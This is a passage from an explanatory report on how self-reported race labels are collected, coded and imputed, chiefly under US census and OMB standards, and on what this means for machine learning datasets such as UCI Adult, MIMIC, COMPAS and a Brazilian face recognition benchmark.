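# Self-reported race as a label in machine learning datasets

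## What a self-reported race label is

A race label is a dataset entry that places a person in a racial or ethnic category, such as Asian, Black or White. The label is self-reported if that person chose the category. Hospitals, lenders, employers and government agencies keep such labels, and machine learning developers use them to build models and to check whether a model works equally well for different groups. A dataset's documentation sometimes describes labels as self-reported when a clerk, a relative or a piece of software supplied them, and later users of the data may have no way to find out. Most research on how much this matters comes from the United States, whose categories do not fit other countries well. In this report, "race" includes ethnicity because the current US federal standard combines the two in a single question.

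### The dimensions of race

Leila, a hypothetical patient, moved from Iran to Texas as a child. When asked to describe herself in her own words, she says she is Iranian. On a job application with five boxes for race, she ticks Asian because Iran is in Asia. Strangers usually assume she is Latina, though she believes they assume she is Arab. When she goes to an emergency department, the clerk enters her race as White without asking her. The hospital's data has a single column for race, so a developer who later obtains it will see only "White" for Leila.

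People can give different answers about the same person's race without lying, because they are answering different questions. The sociologist Wendy Roth's *The multiple dimensions of race* (2016) provides the list that most later work uses: racial identity, self-classification, observed race, reflected race, phenotype and racial ancestry.

Self-reported race is the category or categories a person chooses for themselves when asked. It includes both identity, which is how a person answers when nothing limits their answer, and self-classification, which is the box they tick from those on offer. A dataset usually holds the ticked box, because someone has to sort free-text answers into categories before a computer can tabulate them.

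Observed race is the category another person assigns after seeing or hearing someone. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) brought Roth's list to machine learning researchers. It distinguishes judgements based on appearance alone from those that also draw on accent, language or surname. A clerk who speaks to Leila on the telephone might therefore enter a different category from the clerk who sees her.

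Reflected race is the race a person thinks others see them as. It is easy to mistake for self-reported race because the person gives the answer, but the question is about how others see them. The question also doesn't specify who those others are. The review *Socially-assigned race and health* notes that surveys seldom ask about the race of the perceiver, so a respondent might be thinking of their neighbours or the police.

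Phenotype covers physical traits such as skin tone, hair texture and eye colour, which a researcher can record on a scale without using a racial category. Ancestry is where a person's ancestors came from, and people do not treat it as the same thing as race. *Race, Ethnicity and Ancestry in Unrelated Transplant Matching* reports that when researchers working on matching for the US National Marrow Donor Program asked people about both, 19% gave inconsistent answers. About half of those people reported American Indian ancestry but did not give American Indian as their race. Hanna and colleagues drop ancestry from their version of Roth's list, citing geneticists and sociologists who object to using "race" to mean genetic descent.

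Real cases can be as complicated as Leila's. In the early 2000s, Roth asked 60 New Yorkers born in Puerto Rico or the Dominican Republic how they would answer the census race question (Science News, *To fight discrimination, the U.S. census needs a different race question*). One of them, Salvador, is a kitchen worker in the Bronx with dark skin and Indigenous features who calls himself Puerto Rican. Some Americans see him as Black, and he thinks they see him as Hispanic because of his accent and name. He ticks White on the census. Smith, Martinez and colleagues, in *Beyond the Boxes, Part 3*, quote Roth's explanation that no box fits Salvador's identity, and that in Puerto Rico his mixed ancestry let him consider himself closer to White than to Black.

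Under the old "one-drop rule" on the US mainland, by contrast, any Black ancestry made a person Black. So a person's race can change when they move between the two societies. This fits the way social scientists generally understand race, as a social classification rather than a natural property of bodies. Hanna and colleagues add that a category people have made up can still determine how others treat a person, and they oppose replacing racial categories with substitutes that an algorithm derives from data.

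The US government takes a similar view of its own categories. The Office of Management and Budget (2024), the White House office that sets the federal standard for race data, calls them "socio-political constructs" and says they are not an attempt to define race biologically or genetically. Governments also decide whether to ask about race at all. In September 2026 the Trump administration proposed dropping race from the census, which has included it since 1790, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026).

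The hospital holds Leila's recorded race, which is the category stored in her file, whoever supplied it. Recorded race may reflect any of the dimensions on Roth's list, but is not itself one of them. The Office of Management and Budget recognises four ways to record it: the person answers, someone who knows the person answers, an agency copies the entry from an existing record, or an observer makes a judgement. Researchers often leave out a label's provenance, meaning who supplied it, when, in answer to what question, and how it was coded. Smith and colleagues found that the great majority of the population health studies they examined gave too little information to tell how race had been measured.

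The way race is recorded can change while the column keeps the same name. Until 1950, US census-takers judged people's race themselves, and from 1960 households increasingly filled in the form. The American Indian population grew by about 1.1% a year between 1890 and 1960, when it reached 524,000. By 1990 it was almost 2 million, and the sociologist Carolyn Liebler told Science News that births alone cannot account for the rise. Much of the increase came from the change in who answered the question, so an analyst who treated the earlier and later counts as one series would overestimate how much the population grew.

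### What machine learning developers do with the label

Developers use the entry in Leila's row as a grouping variable, an input or a target, and a wrong entry causes different problems in each role.

When the label is a grouping variable, the model does not use it to make predictions. A tester splits people by race afterward and compares the results. The best-known case is COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a US defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica used records from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, to compare how often Black and white defendants received high scores. Their article set off a debate that shaped the field of algorithmic fairness. The records sorted defendants into Black, White, Hispanic, Asian, Native American and Other. Jeff Larson, one of the journalists, told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had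 assigned people to those categories. The labels may have recorded what defendants said or what officers saw. This leaves unclear which dimension of race ProPublica's finding is about, though it does not refute the finding.

When the label is an input, the model receives it alongside facts such as age and blood pressure. Leila then gets a prediction fitted to patients recorded as White, whether or not she resembles them in ways that affect her health.

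When the label is a target, the model predicts it from a photograph, a voice, or a name and address. The output, called inferred race, is either a category or a probability for each category. If clerks supplied the training labels, the model will at best reproduce the clerks' judgements, and a high accuracy score means only that its predictions match theirs. Analysts often want inferred race because their own dataset has no race column, so the target in one dataset can become a grouping variable in another, where its errors carry over.

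### The label as a measurement

Social scientists have long had a vocabulary for the gap between a thing and the record of it. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought that vocabulary to machine learning. They call something that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or the risk of reoffending, a construct. A dataset holds measurements of the construct, and assumptions link the two. Their simplest illustration is height, which one can at least see. Each reading from a ruler equals the true height plus an error:

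ĥₙ = h + εₙ

If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings approaches the true height h. Errors in the heights that people report on dating websites do not average out to zero, because men exaggerate more often than women and by larger amounts. Those errors are related to gender, and collecting more profiles will not remove them.

Most of Jacobs and Wallach's examples use race to test a model rather than measuring race itself. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) extends their framework to social categories, which it lists among the unobservable constructs. The extension needs care because race has nothing that corresponds neatly to h, the true value. If ten clerks enter White for Leila, their average approaches the way clerks see her, not her identity. Jacobs and Wallach take the practical view that anyone measuring a contested construct should at least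 state which understanding of it they mean. For race, that means naming the dimension being measured. A study that checks hospital records against self-report has chosen self-classification as its standard, which is often sensible, but it has not compared the records with anyone's "true race".

Reliability is how far a repeated measurement gives the same answer. Jacobs and Wallach cite a respected New York teacher whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability rarely changes that fast, so the model is suspect. A change in a person's race label is weaker evidence of error. If Leila ticks Asian at twenty and Middle Eastern at thirty, she may have been careless once, the form may have added a box, or she may have come to think of herself differently. Only carelessness would be plain measurement error. Discordance, the share of people whose category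 differs between two sources or two occasions, counts all such changes together, whatever their cause.

Validity is how well a measurement captures what it is used to stand for. If a clerk enters White every time Leila visits, the label is perfectly reliable, but a researcher can't learn from it how she identifies. Validity comes in degrees and depends on the use. Jacobs and Wallach's clearest example is a model that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted future costs, on the assumption that costs stand for needs. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health, because past spending had also depended on access to care. Costs were therefore a poor measure of need, even if they were recorded accurately. Only 18% of the patients the model selected were Black.

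For categories, the counterpart of the error term ε is a misclassification matrix M. Each entry M(i, j) is the probability that a person recorded as category i in one source is recorded as category j in another, so each row adds up to one. The counts below come from *Self-identified Race and Ethnicity and How this is Perceived*, which uses a 2016 survey of US prisoners. The rows give self-reported race, and the columns give reflected race, the race that prisoners thought other people would assign them.

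| Self-reported race | Black | Latino | White | Multiracial | Asian or American Indian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 5,865 | 10 | 11 | 1,125 | 6 | 7,017 |
| Latino | 267 | 1,768 | 385 | 2,516 | 26 | 4,962 |
| White | 37 | 28 | 7,061 | 894 | 6 | 8,026 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the matrix. The two answers agreed for 88% of White prisoners and 84% of Black prisoners, but for only 36% of Latino prisoners. Across the whole survey, which also covered smaller groups, they differed for 30% of prisoners.

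Of the 1,841 prisoners who thought others saw them as Latino, 96% called themselves Latino. But a researcher who had only these reflected answers would miss nearly two thirds of the prisoners who called themselves Latino.

Prisoners are not typical of the country, and some of the disagreement may come from how the question was asked, since anyone who thought others would name two categories was probably counted as multiracial. But agreement also varies by race outside prisons. *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research* reports that in a general US health survey, people's own race matched the race others assign them for 98% of White respondents, 96% of Black respondents and 35% of Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders.

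### Two measures of disparity

A disparity is a difference between groups in an outcome or in a model's error rate. Two versions are common in machine learning. One is the share of one group that receives a favourable decision, such as a loan, a job or a hospital place, minus the share of the other group that does. The other is the difference in false-negative rates. A group's false-negative rate is the share of people who did not receive the favourable decision among those who should have.

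Suppose a model selects patients for an extra-care programme, and doctors later establish who needed it. These counts are invented.

| Recorded race | Patients | Selected | Needed care | Needed care, not selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 200 | 50 | 80 | 40 |
| White | 400 | 140 | 160 | 40 |

The model selects 25% of the Black patients and 35% of the White patients, a disparity of 10 percentage points. Among patients who needed care, it misses 40 of 80 Black patients (50%) and 40 of 160 White patients (25%), a disparity of 25 points in the false-negative rate. The two disparities can differ this much because the selection rate covers all patients, while the false-negative rate covers only those who needed care.

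Both calculations depend on the first column being correct. If a clerk had entered White for one of the 40 Black patients whom the model missed, the false-negative rates would be 39 in 79 and 41 in 161, and the measured disparity would shrink to just under 24 points, even though the model's predictions would be the same.

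## How forms ask about race and how answers are coded

A self-reported race label depends partly on decisions made by people other than the respondent. The form's designer chooses which boxes respondents see and whether they may tick more than one. If a respondent writes in an answer, a clerk or a computer program converts it into a code. If a respondent leaves the question blank, an agency may fill in an answer. Two datasets can therefore hold different labels for the same person even though both describe them as self-reported.

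In the United States, many of the rules for asking about race and coding the answers come from Statistical Policy Directive 15. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued it in 1977, largely to help enforce new civil rights laws, and revised it in 1997 and 2024. It covers federal surveys and forms as well as the civil rights reports that private organisations send to the government, which helps explain why so many employers use the same racial categories.

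### Two questions or one

Forms that follow the 1997 version usually ask first whether the person is Hispanic or Latino, and then ask about race. The race question offers five categories: White, Asian, Black or African American, American Indian or Alaska Native, and one for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. People may tick more than one. The definition of White includes people with origins in the Middle East or North Africa. Congress requires a sixth category, Some Other Race, on the census and on the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's yearly sample survey.

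This design treats Hispanic as an ethnicity, so someone who ticks Hispanic is still asked to choose a race. Many people can't find one that fits. OMB reports that in the 2020 census, 43.5% of people who identified as Hispanic, more than 23 million, either gave no race or were counted as Some Other Race alone.

The 2024 version replaces both questions with one: "What is your race and/or ethnicity? Select all that apply." The seven equal categories now include Hispanic or Latino, as well as Middle Eastern or North African, which is separate from White. Ticking one box counts as a complete answer. Agencies must also offer more detailed boxes unless they obtain an exemption. Under Middle Eastern or North African, these are Lebanese, Iranian, Egyptian, Syrian, Iraqi and Israeli, with space to write in another group.

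OMB's advisers wanted to add a note telling people that they could report more than one group. In later testing, the note caused noticeably fewer people to do so, and OMB left it out. OMB also forbids a "prefer not to respond" box, although answering is nearly always voluntary, so a person who refuses to answer leaves the same blank as a person who overlooked the question.

### The 2015 National Content Test

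Most of the evidence for the combined question comes from a 2015 Census Bureau experiment. It used a nationally representative sample of 1.2 million addresses, and 51.9% responded (Jones and Bentley, 2017, *Overview of 2015 National Content Test Analysis Report on Race & Ethnicity*). Some households received separate questions about Hispanic origin and race. Others received a combined question, either with write-in spaces alone or with both write-in spaces and detailed tick boxes. Half of the designs included a Middle Eastern or North African box. The bureau then reinterviewed about 75,000 cases to learn how people preferred to identify.

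On paper forms, 27% of Hispanic respondents skipped the separate race question (Bentley and Jones 2017). Online, where the software prompted people once before letting them move on, only about 2% did. In an earlier test, reported in *Nonresponse Rates to the Race Question by Targeted Sample*, about 13% of Hispanic respondents left race blank when it was a separate question, compared with about 1% when the questions were combined.

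About 70% of Hispanic respondents to the combined question ticked only Hispanic. *The Multiracial Complication* (Starr and Pao, 2024) reports that in the same test, the share of all respondents choosing Some Other Race fell from 10.2% to 1.5%, and the share of Hispanic respondents who gave White as their only race fell from about half to 19%.

The bureau concluded that the combined question produces better data, because fewer people skip it and Hispanic respondents answer it more consistently when interviewed again. That is a good reason to prefer it for measuring how people classify themselves. But researchers will have less data for comparing Black and White Hispanic people, since most Hispanic respondents no longer give a second category.

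Some Afro-Latino groups feared that the new combined question on race and ethnicity would undercount them. The test found no significant difference in the number of Afro-Latino people between the combined and separate formats. However, OMB's advisers interviewed Afro-Latino people who had given both Hispanic and Black when they were recruited, and about half ticked only Hispanic on the combined question. The test is much better evidence about the national total, but the interviews suggest that the form may still change what individuals report.

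The results for the Middle Eastern or North African box were clearer. When the box was available, nearly 80% of the people in this group used it. When it was missing, about 85% reported their background under White. Among Iranians, about 80% wrote or ticked Iranian under White when the box was missing, and 85% used the box when it was available. Leila, who ticks Asian when the box is missing, is in the minority.

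To decide who belonged in the category, the bureau compared the definitions of 15 organisations and included the nationalities that more than half of them listed. It also tested groups outside that list, but only 12.6% of Armenian respondents and almost no Somali respondents chose the new box when it was offered. OMB therefore did not name either group under the new category, although some members of the public had asked it to.

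### Fitting several ticks into one column

A form that lets people tick any number of six boxes has 2⁶ − 1 = 63 possible answers, not counting a blank. The 2020 census race question has this many combinations, according to Jensen and Jones in *Measuring the Racial and Ethnic Composition and Diversity*. Adding a seventh box raises the number to 127. Few datasets are large enough to analyse 127 groups separately, so someone has to combine them.

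Suppose a person ticks both Black and Hispanic on the combined question. OMB allows agencies to report this answer in three ways. An agency can count the person once under Black and once under Hispanic, so the group percentages add up to more than 100. It can report people who ticked Black and Hispanic as a separate group. Or it can put everyone who ticked more than one box into a group called Multiracial and/or Multiethnic. OMB warns that the last method may move over half of people who identify as American Indian or Alaska Native into the mixed group, and tells agencies to use it only alongside another method.

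Civil rights reports have usually followed a different rule, counting Hispanic people only as Hispanic, whatever race they selected, and reporting race for everyone else. A developer who receives a single column of final categories can't recover which boxes people ticked, and may not know which rule produced the column.

Who counts as "more than one race" depends on whether Hispanic is treated as a race category. In the National Content Test, about 30% of Hispanic respondents to the combined question also ticked another category, and all of them count as more than one race if Hispanic is included. Starr and Pao point out that the figure is 5.5% if only the older race categories count.

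### Turning written answers into codes

Written answers need their own coding rules. In 2010 the Census Bureau kept only the first 30 characters of each written answer and gave it at most two codes. The bureau's *Improvements to the 2020 Census Race and Hispanic Origin Question Designs* (2021) gives the example of a person who wrote "Mexican American Indian and Portuguese and African American". The limit cut this to "Mexican American Indian and Po", so the bureau never coded the person's Portuguese or African American background.

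For the 2020 census, the Census Bureau kept up to 200 characters of each write-in answer, allowed up to six codes, and stopped giving some kinds of answer priority over others. In 2010, someone who wrote Cuban, Thai and Filipino under race counted only as Asian, because coders had room for two codes and put race groups ahead of Hispanic ones, which left out Cuban. In 2020, the same person counted as Asian and Some Other Race, because coders kept all three answers and the 1997 standard does not treat Cuban as a race.

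The bureau also used written answers to change or add to what people had ticked, according to *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), a review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. It kept every specific race a person had ticked and could add another if the written answer pointed to one. If someone ticked Some Other Race and wrote in a group that belonged to a listed race, the bureau recorded the listed race instead. It also changed some people from non-Hispanic to Hispanic because they had written a word such as Mexican under race.

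The table applies these rules to Leila. In the first three rows she has also answered that she is not Hispanic.

| Form | What Leila marks | Stored category |
|---|---|---|
| Two questions, boxes only | Asian | Asian |
| Two questions, 2020 census | Other Asian, and writes "Iranian" | Asian and White |
| Two questions, 2020 census | Some Other Race, and writes "Iranian" | White |
| Combined question | Middle Eastern or North African, then Iranian | Middle Eastern or North African |

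Leila answers truthfully every time, and how she sees herself has not changed. In the second row she is coded as White because the 1997 standard classifies Iranians as White, although she has never ticked that box. An analyst who needs to compare the combined question with older data could move everyone in the new category back into White, but that would match only the third row, not the first two.

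How to code Leila's answer is less clear if she ticks only Asian on the combined question and writes Iranian. OMB chose not to publish a full list assigning nationalities to categories. It tells agencies to code written answers so they stay comparable with answers to forms without writing space. The Census Bureau (2024) asked for public comment on a revised code list and said any change would need support from federal research and from stakeholders, and would have to fit OMB's definitions.

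### The 2020 multiracial count

Leila's case is unusual, but the new coding rules affected many other people. The bureau had added lines under the White and Black boxes where people could print their origins, and the number of written entries for the race question rose from almost 38 million in 2010 to almost 336 million in 2020. Over the same decade, the number of people counted as having two or more races rose from about 9 million (2.9% of the population) to about 34 million (10.2%), which newspapers reported as a multiracial boom.

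Salvador, the New Yorker born in Puerto Rico who ticks White on the census, could have been labeled differently in 2010 and 2020. The 2020 form added a line under the White checkbox. If he had ticked White and printed "Puerto Rican" on that line, the Census Bureau would have recorded him as White and Some Other Race. In 2010, the same tick would have recorded him only as White.

Hispanic people accounted for about 70% of the increase in people counted as having two or more races. Their number in that group rose from 3.0 million to 20.3 million, and the share of Hispanic people counted as White alone fell from 53% to 20%.

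Starr and Pao argue that the boom was largely an illusion created by the new form and rules. Their best evidence is how suddenly the multiracial share rose. The American Community Survey put it at 3.4% in 2019, under the old methods, and 11.5% in 2020, under the new ones. Births and changes of identity can't triple a population's multiracial share in a year. The pandemic made the 2020 survey less reliable, so Starr and Pao compare 2019 with 2021. Between those years, the number of Hispanic people who were White alone fell by about two thirds, while the number who were White and Some Other Race grew roughly eightfold. In Connecticut, CTData's *Your Feedback Can Shape the Census* found that the multiracial share of Hispanic residents rose from 8% to 40% over the same two years.

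The ages of the people newly counted as multiracial also seem inconsistent with a real change in identity. Starr and Pao would expect young people to lead such a change, as they did between 2000 and 2010. But between 2010 and 2020, the multiracial count rose by almost 700% among people aged 65 and over, and by much less among young people.

Some individual cases are hard to defend. The bureau treated African origins as a sign that a person was Black, so a white immigrant who ticked White and wrote "South African" was coded as both White and Black. Starr and Pao argue that the bureau wrongly treats a national origin as a race and an ancestor's origin as part of a person's identity. They want it to stop using written origins to change the race people ticked. The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition that welcomed the new writing spaces, also told the bureau that its coding may have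 undermined how some respondents meant to identify.

The Census Bureau describes the changes as improvements that recovered details it had previously discarded. Before releasing the 2020 figures, it told users that the data would reflect better questions and coding as well as changes in the population. In a statement replying to Starr and Pao, which Newsday reported, it said the results "reveal the complex way people identify themselves".

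The bureau is right that the 2010 figures were an imperfect baseline, since the old rules could drop one background from an answer that listed three. But that flaw can't explain why people who ticked one box and named one country came to be counted as multiracial. Starr and Pao's explanation is convincing for the Hispanic part of the increase, because the coding rule directly adds people to the category that grew.

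The rise among people who are not Hispanic, from 6.0 million to 13.5 million, is harder to explain. People coded as both White and American Indian or Alaska Native account for the largest part, 2.3 million. Some may have ticked both boxes, while others may have ticked only White and written in a Cherokee ancestor. Starr and Pao can't distinguish the two groups because the bureau has not released the written origins, so they had to use answers to a separate ancestry question instead. The bureau could measure the effect of the new coding by applying both sets of rules to a sample of 2020 answers, but the National Academies found that it had not done so. They concluded that nobody can know the exact size of the effect, though the new methods seem to have played a major role.

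A dataset that takes its multiracial category from these figures therefore includes many people who ticked only one race and were assigned a second by the bureau's rules.

### Filling in blanks

When people leave the race question blank, the Census Bureau fills in an answer, a practice statisticians call imputation. The bureau first looks for other information about the person, such as a race written under the wrong question or an answer to an earlier census. It may also copy the race of someone else in the household. If none of this works, it uses the race of a person in a nearby household.

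In 2020 the US Census Bureau imputed race for 9.2% of people who had at least one answer on their form, up from 4.1% in 2010. The rate was 2.8% among households that filled in the form themselves, 29% where a census-taker had to collect the answers, and 33% in places such as prisons and student dormitories. A neighbour reported the race of about 14% of the people whose answers came through a census-taker.

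Copying race from neighbours can give reasonable totals for a city in which people of the same race live close together. The copied value is much less suitable as a label for one person, and it tends to hide people whose race differs from that of their neighbours. OMB requires agencies to tell users of statistical surveys how they collected, coded and imputed race, but only encourages them to do so for administrative records.

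### The US position in late 2026

Both kinds of form will be in use for some time. New federal collections have had to use the combined question since March 2024, while existing ones originally had until March 2029 to adopt it. OMB first gave agencies 18 months to publish plans for the change. It has postponed that deadline more than once, most recently to March 2027, without further changing the deadline for the forms. The Census Bureau has also reversed its plan to introduce the combined question in the American Community Survey. Until the forms match, "White" will include Middle Eastern people in some federal datasets and exclude them in others.

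In September 2026, the Census Bureau proposed removing race and ethnicity from the 2030 census form. The proposed rule, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), would also change which noncitizens are counted when seats in the House of Representatives are divided among the states. The bureau argues that dividing those seats is the census's only constitutional purpose and that a person's race is irrelevant to it, so the count "should be colorblind". It adds that dropping such questions would protect the quality of the basic count and make the census more efficient.

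Governments use the census for much more than dividing seats among states, which requires only a total for each state. The Census Bureau's website, as the National Academies quoted it in 2023, described race data as "critical in making policy decisions, particularly for civil rights", and noted that states use the data to draw voting districts. For redistricting, the bureau publishes race counts for areas as small as a city block, which a sample survey can't estimate reliably. Methods that infer race from names and addresses also depend on census tables.

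Some critics think the aim is political. *Millions wouldn't be counted and race & ethnicity data wouldn't be gathered* (Schneider, 2026) quotes the political scientist Philip Rocco, who called the proposal "a story about manipulating legislative districts". He seems to mean the exclusion of noncitizens more than the race question, though both would affect the data states use to draw districts. The US public radio network NPR reported that legal challenges were likely.

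The public filed nearly 150,000 comments, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026). As of early December the rule was still a proposal. A separate proposal would end large private employers' reports to the government on how many workers of each race they have. If it is adopted, employers will have one less reason to ask about race in standard categories or to keep the answers.

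### Questions in other countries

Other countries divide people up differently, so a developer can't simply merge their labels with American ones. The 2021 census of England and Wales asked people to choose one of 19 ethnic group boxes under five headings. Some boxes were for mixed backgrounds, such as White and Asian, whereas a US agency creates mixed categories from the boxes a person ticks. Arab had a box under "Other ethnic group", but there was no box for Iranians. Leila would have to write her answer in, and the heading she chose could affect her category.

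Respondents to Brazil's census choose one category for "colour or race": *branca* (white), *preta* (black), *parda* (brown or mixed), *amarela* (yellow, meaning of East Asian origin) or *indígena* (Indigenous). *Parda* is one of the largest groups in the country and has no US equivalent. An analyst who translates it as Black will get very different results from one who translates it as multiracial.

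Canada's census offers a longer list that includes Arab, Latin American and West Asian, and the government uses the answers to decide who belongs to a "visible minority", as Jensen and Jones describe. Australia stopped asking about race after its 1976 census because the public had become uncomfortable with the idea. It asks about ancestry, language and birthplace instead.

France restricts such data most strictly. Its data protection law generally prohibits organisations from processing information about a person's racial or ethnic origin, with exceptions such as explicit consent. In 2007, its Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity could not be based on ethnic origin or race. The French census records nationality and country of birth. If Leila's family had moved to Lyon instead of Texas, her census record would show that she was born in Iran but would not include her race.

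## Where the race labels in machine learning datasets come from

Most race labels in machine learning datasets come from forms designed for another purpose, such as measuring unemployment, admitting patients or registering voters. Developers usually receive the column of labels without the form. *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024) distinguishes asking people directly from observing them, inferring their race, and combining the data with another dataset that already has labels. One column can mix these methods. For example, a hospital clerk may ask one patient's race and guess the next patient's.

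### Household surveys

UCI Adult, one of the most widely used datasets in research on algorithmic fairness, has 48,842 rows, each describing a US resident. The usual task is to predict whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. Barry Becker extracted the rows from the 1994 Current Population Survey, which the Census Bureau runs mainly to measure employment. The survey's interviewers usually speak to one adult, who answers for everyone in the household. So the race label is self-reported for some people and reported by a relative or housemate for others, and the dataset has no column showing who gave the answer.

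The label takes one of five values: White, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Eskimo, and Other. The survey also asked about Hispanic origin, but Becker's extract omits that answer, so an analyst can't separate Hispanic from non-Hispanic White people. White people make up 86% of the rows. The Other category has only 406 people, so it has few high earners to use in estimating a false-negative rate.

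*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) offered developers a larger, newer replacement for the Adult dataset, built from the American Community Survey. As with Adult, one household member usually answers for everyone, and the Census Bureau imputes missing answers. The bureau changed how it codes race in 2020, so a developer who tests a model on the 2019 and 2021 data will be comparing racial groups that were coded differently, and some of any change in the measured disparity could come from the coding.

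### Hospital and justice records

MIMIC contains patient records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and CheXpert contains more than 200,000 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. The race labels in both come from hospital records, which staff normally fill in at registration. Researchers often call these labels self-reported, as Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) did in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, which used X-rays from both hospitals. Staff may well have instructions to ask patients their race, but when a patient arrives unconscious, a relative or a clerk may supply the answer instead.

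MIMIC has a separate race entry for each admission, so a patient who returns can have two different labels. The possible entries include "Patient Declined to Answer" and "Unable to Obtain", which suggests that staff were supposed to ask, but they don't show whether staff asked the patients recorded as White. Other entries reflect Boston's population, such as Cape Verdean under Black, Russian under White, and Portuguese on its own. A developer who wants five groups has to decide where to put the Portuguese patients, and two research teams can make different choices.

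The hospitals probably intended patients to report their own race, but a user of either dataset can confirm only that the hospital recorded the label. Hospital records match patients' own answers much less often for some groups than for others.

ProPublica did not know how the sheriff's office had assigned the race labels in the COMPAS data, so there is even less reason to call them self-reported. The file that most researchers use covers 7,214 defendants and lists 3,696 as African-American, 2,454 as Caucasian and 637 as Hispanic. Because Hispanic is one of the race options, nobody can be recorded as both Black and Hispanic.

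### Mortgage applications

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires most US mortgage lenders to report data on their applicants, and researchers use the public version of this data to study lending decisions. Lenders ask applicants for their ethnicity and race, but applicants may refuse. If an applicant refuses in person or on a video call, the loan officer must record the applicant's race based on appearance or surname, and must tell the applicant so, under instructions from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). If an applicant refuses by post or on a website without video, the lender reports that the applicant did not answer.

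Applicants can also tick several races and pick detailed categories such as Filipino, while a loan officer who goes by appearance or surname can use only the broad ones. Leila would tick Asian, but an officer might enter White based on her surname or Hispanic based on her face.

Since 2018 the public lending data has had a column showing whether the lender recorded an applicant's race from observation or surname. An analyst can remove the rows where it did and see whether the result changes. Few datasets record the source of each person's race label. Removing the rows isn't a complete solution, though, because people who refuse to give their race may differ from people who answer, including in how lenders treat them.

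### Voter files

Several southern US states, including Florida, Georgia and North Carolina, ask for race when people register to vote. Florida's form has a single list of options that includes both Hispanic and multiracial. The person registering normally fills in the form, so "self-reported" is more accurate here than for hospital or jail records.

Sood and Laohaprapanon (2018), in *Predicting Race and Ethnicity From the Sequence of Characters in a Name*, trained a model on Florida's 2017 file of nearly 13 million voters. They removed multiracial and Native American voters because there were so few of them, which left four categories: Asian or Pacific Islander, Hispanic, non-Hispanic Black and non-Hispanic White. The remaining labels still come from the voters, but the model cannot give Native American voters the category they chose.

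The file also leaves out people who haven't registered. Sood and Laohaprapanon note that Black and Hispanic people are especially likely to be missing, and that their model may look more accurate than it is if the missing people's names differ from those in the file.

### Raters who describe themselves

In some datasets the race label describes the people who judged the data. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains raters' judgments of whether a chatbot's replies in conversations were safe, along with each rater's self-reported age, gender, education and race or ethnicity. In one part, 123 US raters judged the same 350 conversations, so an analyst can check whether Black and White raters disagree about the same reply.

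The raters' race labels are accurately described as self-reported. The researchers grouped the raters' answers into broader categories but kept the original answers, so other people can group them differently. The main weakness is the small number of raters, which adding more conversations wouldn't fix. If 123 people fall into five racial groups, each group has about 25 members on average, and one or two unusual raters can shift its results.

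### Brazilian politicians' declarations

Nearly all of these labels use American categories. *UFPR-PEs* (Diano, Biesseck and colleagues, 2026), a Brazilian face recognition benchmark, instead uses the five categories of the Brazilian census. Its labels come from the race or colour that politicians declared when they registered as candidates. The researchers believe it is the first benchmark of its kind to use such records on a large scale. They leave the category *parda* untranslated because "mixed-race" implies mixed ancestry, while the Brazilian category is based on appearance and social perception.

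The benchmark has two parts. The gallery holds 70,861 official portraits, one for each candidate. The test images are 547,519 faces taken from public videos of 5,103 elected politicians who are also in the gallery. Software picked out the faces that resembled each politician's portrait, and annotators then checked every frame and corrected the software's mistakes. The researchers kept blurred and badly lit images, which many other benchmarks leave out.

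They tested one widely used type of face recognition model. It converts each image into a list of 512 numbers, e, and compares two images by their cosine similarity:

CS(e₁, e₂) = (e₁ · e₂) / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖)

A score near 1 means the model rates the faces as nearly identical. For each test image, the model ranked the people in the gallery, and its top match was correct 95.4% of the time. The researchers also divided the images by difficulty.

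| Difficulty | Similarity to the person's own portrait | Images | First choice correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.60 or more | 240,085 | 99.97% |
| Medium | Between 0.30 and 0.60 | 280,008 | 98.97% |
| Hard | 0.30 or less | 27,426 | 19.10% |

Accuracy was close to perfect for every racial group on the easy and medium images. On the hard images, it was highest for white politicians, lower and similar for black and *parda* politicians, and lowest for yellow and indigenous politicians. When the task also included detecting whether the person was in the gallery at all, accuracy was highest for indigenous politicians and still lowest for yellow politicians.

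Diano and colleagues conclude that analysts should consider racial gaps together with image quality, but they overstate how well their results support this. They count an image as hard if it scores poorly against the correct portrait on the same similarity measure that the model uses to identify people, so poor accuracy on hard images is partly built in. In a related test, the model did worse than guessing at telling whether two hard images showed the same person, as one would expect when same-person pairs are selected for their low scores. The share of each group's images that ended up in the hard set would be more informative.

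The results for yellow and indigenous politicians may also depend on very few people. These groups make up 0.4% and 0.6% of Brazil's population, so if the 5,103 politicians matched the population, about 20 would be yellow and 30 indigenous, even if each appeared in many video frames. The researchers report the group results in charts and descriptions, and warn that another model might show different gaps.

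Race labels for Brazilian politicians can come from the declarations in their candidate registration papers. These labels are legally self-declared, but parties submit the papers, so a party official may have filled in the form. Electoral quotas and public funding may also affect what a candidate declares, and some politicians change their declaration between elections. A declaration to an electoral court can differ from what the same person would tell a census-taker.

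### Photographs of faces

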